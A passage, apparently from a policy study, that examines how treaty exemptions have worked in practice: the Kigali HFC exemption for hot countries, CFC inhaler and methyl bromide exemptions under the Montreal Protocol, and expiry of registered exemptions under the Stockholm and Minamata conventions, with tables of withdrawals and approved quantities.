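The Multilateral Fund won't pay to replace HFCs while they are exempt. This avoids paying a state for cuts it has been excused from making, but the state loses money it could have used to convert its factories. A negotiating draft in the Ozone Secretariat's *Appendix III* already contained this condition, so governments could have known about it before they accepted the deal.

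### Eight notices and eight withdrawals

The eight states that gave notice all follow the ordinary schedule. The Ozone Secretariat's *Notification of intention to use the HAT exemption* lists their withdrawal dates and any reasons they offered. The ratification dates are from the Secretariat's *Status of ratification, acceptance or approval of the Kigali Amendment* (2025).

| State | Ratified | Withdrew its notice | Stated reason |
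|---|---|---|---|
| Gambia | May 2021 | 18 July 2024 | None beyond not intending to use it |
| Benin | March 2018 | 15 August 2024 | Not needed, after preparing its HFC plan |
| Senegal | August 2018 | 6 September 2024 | Wanted funding for its HFC plan |
| Chad | March 2019 | 23 September 2024 | None |
| Nigeria | December 2018 | 24 October 2024 | The exemption's implications for approval of its HFC plan |
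| Egypt | August 2023 | 6 December 2024 | None beyond not intending to use it |
| Eritrea | February 2023 | 1 August 2025 | None beyond not intending to use it |
| Guinea-Bissau | October 2018 | 12 September 2025 | None |

By the end of 2025, no country had made full use of the exemption, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*. The exemption therefore can't have weakened the controls much so far, and its record can't be used to test whether exempted use continues after a substitute becomes available. Its effect on membership is harder to judge.

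### Reassurance that nobody needed

The exemption may have reassured governments that never used it. The negotiating record partly supports this. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, governments agreed on the exemption in principle in April 2016, six months before they settled the schedules. Hot countries may have found it easier to discuss deadlines once they had a guarantee for air conditioning. But no government in the Bulletin's account made its agreement depend on the exemption.

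Egypt and Eritrea are the most suggestive cases. Their notices to use the exemption were due by the start of 2023, and both ratified later that year. If they met the deadline, they asked for the exemption before they joined. This is what a state would do if the exemption mattered to its decision to join, though neither has said that it did.

Other states provide evidence against this explanation. Of the 25 eligible states on the ordinary schedule, 22 have ratified, and 14 of those never gave notice. Three of the 14, Djibouti, the Central African Republic and Mauritania, ratified in 2024 or 2025. On a strict reading of the decision, they had already missed the deadline to claim the exemption for the first four years, so it is unlikely to have persuaded them to ratify.

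Ratifications rose from 173 of the Protocol's 198 parties in July 2026 to 176 by 18 November, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). Based on its list of the remaining 22, 82% of the states eligible for the exemption have joined, compared with 90% of the others. The lower rate doesn't mean that the exemption put states off, because negotiators designed it for countries with a particular reason to hesitate, and some of those still outside, such as Libya and Sudan, have had civil wars.

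Better technology may also have made the exemption unnecessary. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) describes propane as a good option for smaller air conditioners and HFC-32 as one for larger systems. HFC-32 warms the climate less than the refrigerants it replaces, but it is still a controlled HFC, so using it counts toward a state's limit, though by less. Propane is flammable, which makes it harder to use in the large systems the exemption covers, because they hold a lot of refrigerant.

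Only Benin said it didn't need the exemption, and it didn't say whether better equipment was the reason. The expert panel's first formal assessment under the exemption is not due until 2028, so the parties have no official finding yet that suitable alternatives exist for all three kinds of equipment.

### The price of using the exemption

Senegal's explanation is the clearest evidence that the loss of funding deterred states. Nigeria's explanation also suggests this, because it was seeking approval for the kind of plan that is the main route to money from the Multilateral Fund. Benin made its decision while preparing such a plan. Chad and Guinea-Bissau gave no reason, and the other three said only that they would not use the exemption, so we cannot attribute all eight withdrawals to money.

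The timing helps explain why states would ask for an exemption when it was already public that using it meant giving up funding. They lost nothing by giving notice, and doing so kept the option open. A government had to weigh the loss of funding only when it decided which equipment to include in its funding plan.

A state loses funding only for the exempted HFCs, and only while the exemption lasts. Seidel and colleagues had suggested a similar arrangement, in which the Fund would first help remove barriers to safe alternatives, then pay for conversion once the exemption ended. But a state that waits can't be sure how much money will be left. The US$695 million agreed for 2027–2029 is well below the US$1.23–1.69 billion that the expert panel had estimated, according to an earlier allAfrica report.

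Nigeria and Egypt are examples of what a funded plan can provide. In July 2026 the Fund approved a package of nearly US$18 million for Nigeria, according to the UN's development agency (UNDP 2026). The package is part of a portfolio that also covers ozone-depleting chemicals, so Nigeria might have received some of the money anyway. Egypt is testing evaporative and other cooling methods that need less refrigerant, according to Refindustry's *UNEP partners assess Kigali delivery ahead of 2029 HFC cut*.

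The loss of funding resembles the penalty in the bargaining models, but it is oddly designed because it depends on how much a state relies on the Fund rather than on how easily it could switch. Senegal had money to lose, but the UAE does not request money from the Fund, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *EIA Briefing to the 98th Meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026), so it could use the exemption at almost no financial cost. A poor country with a real need might therefore give up the exemption while a rich one with a weaker need keeps it.

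Generous limits also made the exemption less valuable. The same briefing reports that 69 of 84 approved plans set consumption targets for 2029 above the country's average consumption in 2020–2022. This is partly because the baseline's HCFC portion adds an allowance on top of past HFC use. A state with room to grow under its limit gains little from exempting its air conditioners, so even a small loss of funding would be a good reason to withdraw from the exemption.

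The Environmental Investigation Agency found five countries above their freeze levels. Mali and Cabo Verde exceeded theirs by the most. Mali was eligible for the exemption but never gave notice that it would use it. Its excess may be unrelated to air conditioning, and the Ozone Secretariat attributes some apparent breaches to mistakes in the original baseline data.

### What the later schedule did

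For any state that could get the later schedule, it was a better offer than the exemption. It covers every use of HFCs and lasts longer, and states can use it without giving separate notice or losing funding. The later schedule may explain how the amendment won the support of India and the Gulf states, but not why the eight states withdrew, since none of them was on it.

By the October 2016 meeting in Kigali, countries had settled the exemption in principle but not the schedules. India's proposed schedule for developing countries would have avoided about 26 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2050, roughly a third of what the North American proposal would have avoided. Kuwait, speaking for the Article 5 parties, then proposed two sets of baseline years. China said that developing countries had very different positions and that each could choose the years that suited it. Hot countries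 evidently wanted more than the exemption. The UAE said it could not manage the difficulties of cooling in extreme heat alone and asked for financial and technical help.

India provides the clearest evidence because it got the later schedule but could not use the exemption. It could therefore have joined because of the later schedule, but not because of the exemption. India ratified on 27 September 2021, before any of the other nine.

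The rest of the group took longer. The UAE ratified in April 2024, Bahrain in July, Kuwait and Oman in November, Saudi Arabia in September 2025 and Pakistan in October 2025. Iran, Iraq and Qatar still haven't joined. The group's limits don't begin until 2028. That delay may have made ratification acceptable to the six that joined, but it also gave them less reason to hurry.

Diplomacy explains some of the timing. IIR's *The UAE ratifies the Kigali Amendment* links the UAE's decision to a cooling pledge at the COP28 climate summit. Kuwait and Oman ratified shortly after the Ozone Secretariat had called for every party to join by October 2026. The amendment also provides for later controls on HFC trade with states that have not joined, which gives countries that export or import HFCs a separate reason to join.

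Indonesia, Thailand and Cambodia wanted their freeze to start in 2025, and Thailand feared its industry would not be ready by 2024. They didn't get the extra year, but all three have since ratified. Refusing a request therefore doesn't always keep a state out of a treaty, although one year is a much smaller concession than the one the ten states received. Funding may have mattered more. The EU said during the final session that many parties would agree only if there was new money, which fits the strong association between assistance and ratification across environmental treaties.

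On this evidence, the later schedule and the money probably did more to widen membership than the exemption did. The exemption may have helped governments begin serious negotiations, but their later choices don't show that they needed it.

The nine later-schedule states on the list still have until about 1 January 2027 to give notice. The Ozone Secretariat did not include the exemption among the main outcomes of the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, so the existing terms appear unchanged. If the UAE claims the exemption while states that depend on the Fund do not, that would strengthen the case that those states decline it because they would lose funding. If none of the nine claims it, better equipment or generous limits would be a more likely explanation.

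## Annual quantity records: inhalers and methyl bromide under case-by-case review

Unlike the Kigali Amendment's exemption for hot countries, two older exemptions under the Montreal Protocol have a long record of use. Developed countries phased out CFCs in 1996 and methyl bromide in 2005, but the parties continued to approve CFCs, mostly for asthma inhalers, and methyl bromide for farmers. Experts examined the requests, and the parties then approved a number of tonnes for each country, usually for one year at a time. If the persistence claim is right, these quantities should have held steady or grown once substitutes existed.

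### From application to accounts

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005) describes the procedure for essential uses. The panel is the Protocol's group of experts on substitutes. A company that wants an exemption applies to its own government, which decides whether to nominate the use. Nominations are due by 31 January. The panel gives each nomination to a specialist committee, which can question experts in the nominating country. By 30 April the panel either recommends approval or reports that it can't. Governments discuss the recommendation at a mid-year meeting and decide at their annual meeting, where they can attach conditions. The company may then obtain the approved quantity, if it can find a willing supplier.

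Requests for methyl bromide went through a similar review. The EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information* says the agency invited users to apply each year. For inhalers, the EPA's *Essential Uses of CFCs for Metered-Dose Inhalers* explains that the agency divided the US quantity among companies and could not allocate more than the parties had approved.

Governments also have to account for what they receive. For methyl bromide, they report how much was in stock at the start of the year and how much was acquired, used and left over. In 2023, Canada acquired the 4.65 tonnes the parties had approved, used all of it and had none left, according to the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024).

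### Two tests of need

Under the test the parties adopted in 1992, a use is essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, including its cultural and intellectual life. It must also have no feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* set the critical-use test for methyl bromide in 1997. A use qualifies if going without the chemical would cause a "significant market disruption" and the user has no feasible alternative suited to the crop and circumstances. Strawberry growers could therefore argue that losing the fumigant would hurt their market, though they could hardly argue that society needed it to function. The first round of requests included 352 tonnes for golf-course turf.

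The tests also differ in who applies them. For methyl bromide, the nominating government judges whether the market disruption would be significant, and the parties asked the panel to review only the other criteria. The panel could therefore dispute a government's claim that no alternative existed, but not its claim of significant market disruption.

The critical-use test was stricter than the 1992 test in one respect, because it required developed countries to show that they had research programmes to develop and introduce alternatives. The parties later asked inhaler companies for similar evidence, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008). The parties also told the companies not to mislead customers about CFC-free products.

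### Inhalers

A metered-dose inhaler uses a propellant gas to deliver a fixed amount of medicine, and for decades that gas was usually CFC. The Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions* lists 13,870 tonnes of CFCs approved for 1996. The approved quantity had halved by 2001, but for 2004 the parties approved 7,720 tonnes, 14% more than for 2001, although CFC-free inhalers were already on sale. The quantity then fell to 3,321 tonnes for 2005 and 682 for 2009.

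In November 2003 the parties decided that, once their 2005 meeting began, they would approve no more CFCs for a developed country's essential uses unless it had submitted a plan to phase out CFCs in inhalers containing only salbutamol, a common asthma drug. The plan had to name a date after which the country would stop requesting CFCs for these inhalers.

The EU had proposed the rule. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–14 November 2003* (2003), the United States supported ending the use of CFCs in inhalers but objected to a 2007 deadline, and Russia said the new inhalers were expensive. An industry consortium sided with the EU, noting that it had invested in alternatives. Companies that had a substitute to sell had less reason to defend the exemption.

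The rule may have hastened the decline, but it can't fully explain the drop in 2005, because the parties had approved that year's quantities before governments' plans were due in June. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Essential-use exemptions approved by the Meetings of the Parties*, the EU's quantity fell from 3,928 tonnes to 1,030 and the American quantity from 2,975 to 1,902. Together these cuts made up 90% of the drop. These governments may have been preparing for the rule, or their manufacturers may already have been switching.

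In 2010 the approved quantity rose to 2,488 tonnes because the CFC phase-out date for developing countries had arrived and their inhaler makers needed exemptions for the first time. Developing countries received 2,064 tonnes of the total, including 972 for China and 344 for India. The quantity for countries already in the exemption process fell from 682 tonnes to 424. The rise in the total is therefore not evidence that inhaler makers were using more CFCs.

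The parties gave their last approvals to China and Russia, a combined 258 tonnes for 2015. Over 20 years they had approved about 101,400 tonnes of CFCs, a small part of it for purposes other than inhalers. For instance, only 212 of Russia's 312 tonnes for 2011 were for inhalers, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The EPA's *Exemptions for Essential Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons for Metered-Dose Inhalers* confirms that all former essential uses in the United States have moved to ozone-safe alternatives.

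This record gives the persistence claim only limited support. Exempted use continued for several years after the first substitutes appeared, but a substitute for one drug doesn't help a patient who needs a different drug or can't afford the substitute. The exemption ended once alternatives had become widespread.

### The fight over methyl bromide

Methyl bromide kills fungi, insects and worms in soil and stored crops. Factories made about 76,000 tonnes of it for agriculture in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service (2004). At a 1997 meeting, the parties set 2005 as the final phase-out date for developed countries and adopted the critical-use test.

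That timing suggests a feasibility bargain, in which the exemption made the deadline acceptable. The sociologist Gareau (2010) supports part of this account in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, which describes an earlier provision for critical agricultural uses as a response to opposition from American farming interests. But Gareau also reports that the US government had wanted an international deadline earlier than 2005, because US law required use to stop by 2001 and the government did not want foreign growers to keep using the chemical for longer. So the government, at least, probably did not need the exemption to accept the 2005 deadline.

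The parties considered the first nominations for methyl bromide exemptions in Nairobi in November 2003. Twelve countries had submitted 95 nominations for a total of 14,903 tonnes. The EU wanted to cap each country's exemption at 30% of its previous consumption, but the United States said the cap had no legal basis. The United States, Canada and New Zealand wanted approvals to cover several years, while the panel's experts recommended one year because longer approvals might discourage work on alternatives. Some developing countries feared that their farmers would lose sales to competitors who could still use methyl bromide.

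The dispute extended beyond the EU and the United States. The Congressional Research Service (2003) described the EU as at odds with many other industrialised countries that wanted larger quantities. Members of the US Congress had added to the pressure by introducing bills to exempt some approved uses permanently, but none became law.

After a week of talks, the parties had not reached an agreement. In its closing statement, which Gareau quotes, the American delegation warned that refusing its request "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported international action. Gareau takes this as a threat to leave the Protocol, but the quoted passage doesn't mention leaving.

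The parties met again in Montreal in March 2004 for the first extraordinary meeting in the Protocol's history. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004), they limited both how much methyl bromide each country could use and how much it could newly produce or import. The second limit could not exceed 30% of the country's 1991 level, and any use beyond that limit had to come from stocks. Together, 11 countries could use 13,256 tonnes in 2005, of which 12,153 could be new. The parties approved these quantities for one year only and required countries that wanted later exemptions to submit a national strategy for ending the use.

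The United States got most of the methyl bromide it requested, but not the multi-year approval it wanted. After further approvals later in 2004, its total for 2005 was 9,553 tonnes, 11% less than it had requested. There were rumours in 2004 that it might withdraw from the treaty, but its officials reaffirmed their commitment to the Protocol's goals, and it stayed. This shows that the parties could refuse part of a powerful country's request without it leaving, though we can't tell whether it would have stayed after a much larger cut.

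The meeting also exposed a weakness in the expert review. A co-chair of the methyl bromide committee said it gave nominating countries the "benefit of the doubt" when it couldn't verify their claims. Lobbying continued during the meeting. California's strawberry growers asked for a change to their proposed exemption, and the committee seemed to support flexibility. After the EU objected, the committee said delegates had misunderstood it.

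### Did the looser test protect American growers?

Gareau mainly argues that the critical-use test replaced concern for society with concern for particular growers' profits. The test allowed the US government to use studies from specific sites to override the committee's view that alternatives were viable. Agricultural economists at the University of California, Davis, partly funded by the California Strawberry Commission, estimated the market disruption. Other economists concluded that ending methyl bromide use would benefit society overall, and one study found that growers would bear only a fraction of the costs in the American request. Gareau thought the growers' real concern was losing sales to China.

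The US government gave a different account in its *2003 Nomination for a Critical Use Exemption for Methyl Bromide* (2003), pointing out that it had kept consumption below the Protocol's limits for a decade and had phased out the chemical where feasible. Both accounts could be partly true, since a grower may have no equally cheap alternative on a particular field even though the country as a whole would gain from ending the use.

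Gareau wrote while the American exemption was still running, and the complete record now provides a test. The panel's 2024 report records the quantities that the parties approved:

| Year of use | United States (tonnes) | EU (tonnes) | Other developed countries (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9,553 | 4,393 | 2,104 |
| 2007 | 6,749 | 689 | 1,723 |
| 2009 | 4,262 | 0 | 993 |
| 2011 | 2,055 | 0 | 288 |
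| 2013 | 562 | 0 | 49 |
| 2016 | 235 | 0 | 35 |
| 2017 | 0 | 0 | 35 |

The looser test did not protect American growers permanently, since their exemption ended after 2016 even though the test had not changed. In 1998, according to Gareau, the committee had found alternatives for 95% of methyl bromide uses and concluded that no crop needed it. The parties still approved about 41,900 tonnes for the United States between 2005 and 2016, roughly two-thirds of all critical-use approvals. The methyl bromide record supports the persistence claim better than the inhaler record does, because use continued for years after experts thought most users could switch.

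The wording of the test is a weaker explanation than Gareau suggests. The EU applied under the same test and received no exemptions after 2008, while the United States kept receiving them for another eight years. Something else must account for most of the difference, such as their governments' policies, the strength of their farm lobbies or the conditions on their farms. American exemptions also lasted longer under the stricter test, at 15 years for CFCs compared with 12 for methyl bromide.

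Approved quantities of methyl bromide also fell faster. Nine years after developed countries' phase-out dates, CFC approvals had fallen to 24% of their first-year level and methyl bromide approvals for developed countries to 3%. This comparison makes the methyl bromide review look better than it was, because its first approvals were so generous. The American quantity for 2005 was about 37% of the country's 1991 level, so it probably included many uses that were easy to replace.

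Industry interests could explain part of the difference between the two chemicals. Gareau quotes a co-chair of the methyl bromide committee, who said that the chemical's makers sold no alternatives, so they had no business reason to promote them. Unlike the inhaler companies, they would simply lose a market. If this was the main problem, a stricter test would have helped only if the experts had enough information to apply it against the industry's wishes.

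*Lessons from the Montreal Protocol delay in phasing out methyl bromide* (Gareau, 2015) repeats the criticism that some actors were able to put profit and politics ahead of precaution. By then the American quantity was down to 377 tonnes, 4% of its 2005 level. The original article had also predicted that future phase-outs would be unlikely or at best sluggish without clear economic gains for the United States. That was about right for methyl bromide, which was phased out slowly.

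### The last few tonnes

Developing countries had to phase out methyl bromide by 2015. They had replaced 91.5% of the controlled uses by then, largely through projects paid for by the Multilateral Fund, other governments and their own budgets. Only Argentina, China, Mexico and South Africa received critical-use exemptions, which peaked at 388 tonnes for 2016. The funded projects probably kept this figure low by replacing uses before anyone needed to ask for an exemption.

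Total requests fell from 18,704 tonnes in more than 140 nominations for 2005 to 2.85 tonnes in a single nomination for 2025. That nomination came from Canada, for a Prince Edward Island nursery that grows young strawberry plants. The parties approved it in full and noted in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8* that Canada had committed not to ask again for 2026.

Despite the overall decline, some countries' annual quantities changed little. Canada requested 5.261 tonnes for each year from 2015 to 2021, and Australia received between 28 and 33 tonnes every year from 2011 to 2022. Annual review can therefore become routine for a small user whose circumstances don't change.

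Such users may face a real obstacle. On Prince Edward Island, concerns about groundwater ruled out the main replacement fumigants, and Canada said that growing the plants without soil was difficult and expensive to scale up. Because an alternative that works in one country may be unavailable in another, the critical-use test covers local circumstances. However, these are also the hardest thing for an outside expert to check.

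### What falling totals cannot prove

Actual use can be lower than the approved quantity. In 2003, other countries asked why the United States wanted more CFCs for inhalers than it had consumed the year before, and it replied that it was planning for the worst case. For methyl bromide, the seven parties that reported on their 2005 exemptions had used about 11,540 tonnes, 72% of their approved total. Part of a later fall in approvals could therefore come from removing unused allowance, without any farmer changing practice.

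Actual use can also exceed the approved quantity, because some users had stocks from before the phase-out. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel therefore warns that lower approvals are not direct evidence that farmers adopted alternatives. Use can also continue after a country's exemption ends. Argentina's last exemption was for 2022, but it reported consumption in 2025 that it had not explained by August 2026, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

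These totals exclude the largest remaining use of methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment fumigation, which kills pests on traded goods and needs no annual approval. In 2024, 39 parties used about 8,000 tonnes for this purpose, more than 2,000 times Canada's final exemption. How a country classifies its use can also affect whether it appears to exceed its limit. Sri Lanka's 2024 consumption first looked like a possible breach, but it counted as zero toward the limit once the government confirmed that the gas was for quarantine and pre-shipment.

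Methyl bromide use under the reviewed exemption nearly disappeared, while thousands of tonnes of use remain under the unreviewed one, which suggests that review made a difference. But methyl bromide may have been harder to replace for fumigating cargo than for preparing strawberry fields, whatever the rules. Farmers might also have switched without annual review, because of national pesticide rules or better alternatives.

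Cuts to individual requests are somewhat stronger evidence that the review mattered. Between 2005 and 2025 the parties approved about 86% of the methyl bromide that developed countries requested. Some of the other 14% would have gone to growers who then had to use old stocks, switch to alternatives or do without. The figure leaves out requests that governments reduced or never made because they expected the experts to object, so the review's full effect could be larger.

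## Exemption registers: whether expiry dates lead to substitution

Under the Montreal Protocol, inhaler makers and strawberry growers needed a new approval almost every year. Under the Stockholm and Minamata conventions, an exemption usually lasts five years and then ends unless the parties extend it. Most of these exemptions have ended on time, but it is harder to tell whether the uses ended too.

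### How a registration ends

Under the Stockholm Convention, an exemption normally expires five years after the listing takes effect. A state can register for one without other states' approval, and it can choose an earlier end date or withdraw its registration at any time. If it asks for an extension, other states can comment on its reasons before the Conference of the Parties decides. Once no state is registered for a use, no new registrations are allowed, so an industry that discovers a need later has to get the listing amended, as happened with UV-328 in aircraft.

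The five-year exemption period can start later for a state that accepts a listing late. Japan initially opted out of the PFOA listing, so its exemption for implantable medical devices runs until February 2030, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Register of Specific Exemptions*. The EU's exemption for the same use ended in July 2025. Opting out and accepting later can therefore work like a longer exemption.

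### Lapsed, extended and unclaimed exemptions

The Stockholm Convention's *Expiration of specific exemptions* lists the exemptions that have ended. The counts below include production and use as separate entries, as the register does.

| Chemical | Parties that registered | What happened to the entries |
|---|---|---|
| Aldrin, dieldrin, heptachlor and hexachlorobenzene | None shown | The exemptions closed unclaimed in 2009 |
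| Endosulfan, an insecticide | 4 | All 5 ended between 2014 and 2019 |
| HBCDD, a flame retardant | 7 | All 11 ended between 2017 and 2021 |
| Short-chain chlorinated paraffins (SCCPs), relatives of MCCPs | 2 | All 3 ended in December 2023 |
| PFOA | 9 | 36 ended between 2023 and 2025; 1 extended to 2030; 8 due to end in June 2026; 12 with later dates |

Extensions are very rare. The conference has considered requests from only one state, South Korea, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Requests for extension of an exemption in the Register*. This is a better record than the bargaining models would suggest, since firms in those models have good reason to doubt that an expiry date will hold. But the parties have made extensions less necessary by writing later dates into some listings. Seven of the 12 remaining PFOA entries cover a chemical for making medicines, a use that may continue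 until 2036.

Campaigners expected states to make more use of the exemptions than they did. When the parties listed SCCPs in 2017, IPEN's *Loopholes for DecaBDE and SCCPs Undercut Treaty Additions* called the exemptions "extensive loopholes". Only China and Viet Nam registered for them, but Viet Nam alone estimated its use at 15,000 tonnes a year, so the short register doesn't show that exempted use was small. Some states may not have registered because the listing didn't bind them, so they needed no exemption.

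Registration doesn't prove use either. Argentina registered for PFOA in firefighting foam because old foam might still be in some buildings, although it appeared not to import or use the chemical. Zambia registered for endosulfan in case pests became resistant to the alternatives. At a meeting of the convention's review committee in 2025, IPEN complained that parties were adding exemptions "just in case", according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 29 September* (2025). That fairly describes these two registrations, though registering as a precaution may do no harm if the state never uses the chemical.

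### South Korea's firefighting foam

South Korea first asked for more time in May 2024 and revised its requests that December. It had already banned the manufacture, import and sale of firefighting foam containing PFOA or PFOS, a related chemical, but it still had stocks. Petrochemical plants, airports and other sites might need them for large fires if the alternatives didn't work well enough, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the position to be taken* (2025). The EU supported the requests, and in 2025 the conference extended both exemptions by four years, to 2 June 2030.

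Five other parties let their exemptions for PFOA foam end in 2025: the EU, New Zealand, Norway, the UK and Viet Nam. New Zealand had said it needed time to find suitable products, clean or replace equipment and dispose of waste. Its exemption ended after the normal five years, which suggests South Korea could have done the same, unless its sites face larger fires or hold more old foam. The register lists no quantity for South Korea's foam, so outsiders can't use the register to compare the two countries' difficulties.

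The extension is weak evidence for the persistence claim, because it covers existing stocks and South Korea's own ban prevents it from adding to them. The extension also covers only foam. Eight of South Korea's other PFOA entries, for uses such as semiconductors and protective textiles, were also due to end in June 2026, and the conference extended none of them.

### Three outcomes under the mercury treaty

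The Minamata Convention has a similar five-year rule, but the parties can extend an exemption only once for each product and phase-out date. Thirteen parties registered exemptions from the 2020 dates for products such as batteries, lamps and thermometers. In November 2025 the conference received its first extension requests, from Bangladesh, India and Thailand. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025) says several delegates doubted that the requests met the treaty's requirements, which include a plan to end the need for the exemption. Two of the countries added information to their requests, and the conference granted all three.

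The other ten parties' product exemptions ended on 31 December 2025, and the Minamata Convention's *Decision MC-6/7* (2025) confirms that no state can register again for the 2020 dates. Even the three countries with extensions gave up part of their original exemptions. India's original exemption covered every listed product, but its extension covers only switches and relays, one type of lamp, antiseptics and measuring devices. Bangladesh's extension runs until 2030 for batteries and pesticides, but only until 2028 for switches and 2027 for one type of lamp.

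The expiry date therefore seems to have made governments reconsider what they needed. But no extension request that reached a decision under either convention has been refused. The dates have held only where states didn't ask for more time, and the next government that wants an extension can reasonably expect to get one. The African Group had called for clearer procedures, and the conference responded by setting a timetable for future requests, but it did not tighten the test of need.

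Mexico missed a deadline without having an exemption. The Minamata Convention required parties to stop using mercury by 2025 in chlor-alkali plants, which make chlorine and caustic soda. In March 2024 Mexico became the first party to report itself to the treaty's compliance committee, saying it would be late, according to the convention's *Report on the work of the Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2025). The committee asked for a strategy with a timetable, indicators of progress and a responsible authority. Mexico submitted one in January 2025. The committee welcomed it and recommended that Mexico finish by 2028.

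Mexico did not end this use by the 2025 deadline, but the deadline led to a plan and regular reporting. Argentina, Ghana, Iran, Peru and the United States have exemptions that let them use mercury in chlor-alkali production until 2030. Mexico is in breach, but it is supposed to stop two years before those exemptions expire. Its new date is only a recommendation, though, and other states might handle a missed deadline less openly.

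Producers of vinyl chloride, the raw material for PVC plastic, have no fixed deadline to stop using mercury catalysts. They must stop five years after the conference finds that mercury-free catalysts are technically and economically feasible. The EU, Norway and the United States proposed such a finding in 2025, and the African Group and at least seven other parties supported it. China said the feasibility of the alternatives was highly uncertain, and both China and India asked for more discussion. During the talks that followed, one party refused to accept the evidence at all. The conference postponed the question to its next meeting, as it had in 2023, so the five years have not begun.

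This rule requires agreement to end a use rather than to continue it. The parties have never settled whether they can vote on matters of substance, so in practice they need consensus. India needed it to keep its product exemptions after 2025, while opponents of mercury catalysts need it to end the catalysts' use. A producer also has little reason to prove that an alternative works if the proof triggers a deadline for ending mercury use. The rule can succeed when less is at stake. In 2023 the parties agreed that mercury-free methods were feasible for making sodium and potassium methylate and ethylate, a group of industrial chemicals.

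Vinyl chloride supports the claim that permitted uses persist better than the extended product exemptions do, because the use remains lawful even though many governments think a workable substitute exists. A fixed end date might have kept some large users out of the treaty, but the 2025 talks provide no evidence on that.

### Why an exemption lapses

An exemption can lapse for at least three reasons. The deadline may have forced users to switch to substitutes, they may have switched already, or they may have continued the exempted use without reporting it. All three appear the same in a register, but other evidence should distinguish them.

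| Reason for the lapse | Use before the deadline | Use after the deadline | Useful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The date forced substitution | Falls as the date approaches, and falls later where the date is later | Close to zero | Company investment plans and yearly sales of the chemical and its substitute |
| Substitution had already happened | Already low before anyone expected a deadline | Close to zero | Sales from before the listing |
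| Use continued unreported | Changes little | Continues | Customs records, product tests and site inspections |

The first two reasons are hard to separate because a deadline can affect companies before it arrives. In the foreword to the Minamata Convention's text, the United Nations said that the negotiations and the expected phase-out dates were already prompting companies to convert. The claim is plausible, though it comes from the treaty's promoters. A deadline may have contributed to a fall in use that came before it, so researchers need sales figures from before companies expected any restriction.

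HBCDD, which manufacturers used in foam insulation for buildings, provides some of the best evidence on whether expiry dates lead to substitution. The EU registered production and use of 13,000 tonnes a year but chose to end its exemption on 21 August 2017, the day its authorisation under REACH expired. Exemptions in Brazil, Czechia, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye ran until November 2019. The EU's date came from its own chemicals law, so the treaty's five-year limit probably didn't cause EU producers to switch.

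China's exemption for HBCDD lasted until 26 December 2021. In December 2016 its government had announced that production, use and trade would end that day. China had stated in the register that it lacked appropriate alternatives, yet European producers were due to finish switching more than four years before the Chinese deadline. If Chinese factories kept using HBCDD until the last permitted day, the exemption prolonged its use and the expiry date ended it. But the register contains only the government's commitment, and China gave no figure for its use. Yearly production figures and tests of insulation made after 2021 would show whether and when factories stopped.

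Costa Rica and Guatemala both had exemptions to use endosulfan against the coffee berry borer, a beetle. Costa Rica asked for only two years, and its exemption ended in October 2014. Guatemala said no other product controlled the pest, and kept its exemption until December 2019. If Costa Rican growers stopped using endosulfan in 2014, Guatemala kept its exemption for five years after a nearby country began managing without the chemical. Local conditions might explain the difference. But Guatemala didn't ask for an extension in 2019 either, so its growers had found an alternative, accepted more damage or continued using endosulfan illegally.

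Nigeria is a clearer case of early substitution. It registered an exemption for lindane, a treatment for lice and scabies, saying it had no alternative. It withdrew the exemption in October 2012, almost three years before the treaty would have ended it, and named alternative medicines in its withdrawal notice.

The register also shows that use can continue after an exemption lapses. Viet Nam's registrations for 12 uses of PFOS, including metal plating, all ended in August 2015. When it registered again under new rules that took effect in December 2020, it said it still used PFOS in metal plating and firefighting foam. Some of this use may have been lawful. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2019/639* (2019) shows that PFOS foam was still a permitted purpose in 2019, when the EU wanted to replace that permission with a temporary exemption. A lapsed entry can therefore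 conceal continued use, whether illegal or allowed under another clause.

### Company and trade data

The registers rarely contain the figures needed to tell these explanations apart. None of the 36 expired PFOA entries gives a quantity; states wrote "unknown", "not provided" or "to be updated" instead. According to a Minamata Convention summary, by August 2025 only three parties had submitted the required information on facilities that use mercury. Yet five parties had exemptions for chlor-alkali production alone.

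One entry in the Stockholm register does name a company, KMG. Mexico registered it as the producer of 6,800 tonnes a year of pentachlorophenol, a wood preservative for utility poles. Almost all of it went to the United States, which is not a party to the convention. The exemption ended on 15 December 2021. With one producer and one main customer country, a researcher could check whether the plant closed and whether American imports stopped. If American firms then bought the chemical elsewhere, the expiry date would have moved production without reducing use. If they had already begun switching to other preservatives, the plant might have closed even without the deadline.

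Trade data would be especially useful for mercury products, because the treaty's dates apply to their manufacture, import and export but not their use (Minamata Convention, 2024). Hospitals can lawfully keep their old mercury thermometers after the deadline. Falling imports would show that they had stopped buying new ones, but a survey would be needed to show that they had replaced the old ones.

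The 2025 decisions also allow a better comparison. Thailand can import mercury thermometers and several kinds of mercury lamp until 2030, while Canada, China and Peru lost their exemptions for some of the same products at the end of 2025. If the deadline matters, trade in those products should have fallen sharply around that date in Canada, China and Peru, and should fall later in Thailand. If trade fell at the same time everywhere, cheaper substitutes would be a more likely cause. Smuggled goods would not appear in customs records, so inspectors would also have to test what shops sell.

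## Application files: the applicant's burden of proof under EU chemicals law

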